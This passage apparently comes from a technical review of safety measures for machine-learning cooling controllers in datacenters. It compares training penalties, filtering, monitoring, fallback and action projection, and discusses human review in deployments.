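The squared distance keeps the policy's action close to the recorded action $a$. The term $\ell$ comes from a model of how heat moves through the room, built as a graph that links each sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units. One part of the model predicts the change from the current state to the next, and another predicts the same change backwards in time. If both are right, the predicted changes are equal and opposite. $\ell$ measures how far they are from being equal and opposite, so it discourages actions for which the two predictions are inconsistent.

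Like an action projection, this objective uses a squared distance between two actions, but here it pulls the policy towards what the previous controller did, whether or not the policy's own choice would have been unsafe. This distance is only one term in a sum, and it is applied during training. The objective does not forbid dangerous actions in states unlike those in the records, such as when several cooling units in a room have failed.

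### Recent deployments

Newer evidence from operating plants is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* reports that predictive control reduced cooling energy by 15–25%, but this range covers both a simulation and a pilot deployment.

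Some developers still leave the final decision to people, as Google first did. The system in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, developed with records from the Frontier supercomputer, recommends changes for a reviewer to check. The system rejects changes that would take the plant outside the conditions in the training data. The study cites a post by Meta on training cooling controllers in a simulator, and Meta's safeguards may differ from Google's.

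### Comparing the safeguards

The table includes action projection for comparison, although the evidence for it in datacenters comes from simulations:

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it needs to know | What happens when it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ranges and step limits (Lazic and colleagues, BCOOLER) | On each setting, before it reaches the equipment | Settings that were safe in the past | A permitted setting overheats the room when the load changes |
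| Candidate filtering (BCOOLER, Google) | Before the controller chooses an action | The effect of each action on every limited sensor | A wrong prediction lets an unsafe action through |
| Local verification (Google, BCOOLER) | In the plant, after the choice | The plant's own operating limits | A harmful action that breaks no local rule goes ahead |
| Penalty and closeness to records (offline method) | During training | Varied records of safe operation | The policy acts unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions |
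| Monitoring and fallback (Google, BCOOLER) | After a violation, or when no safe action is found | Correct readings and a reliable backup controller | The plant stays in an unsafe state until someone intervenes |
| Action projection (simulated datacenters) | After the policy proposes an action | The effect of actions on every limited sensor | A wrong prediction leads to a wrong correction |

Google and the BCOOLER team combined several of these safeguards, which helps most when the safeguards fail for different reasons. If a wrong prediction defeats the filter, a monitor that reads the thermometers directly can still detect the rising temperature. A faulty thermometer is more dangerous because it can give the same wrong reading to the filter, the monitor and the backup controller. A second, independent thermometer would help in that case, but a projection layer that used the faulty one would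 not.
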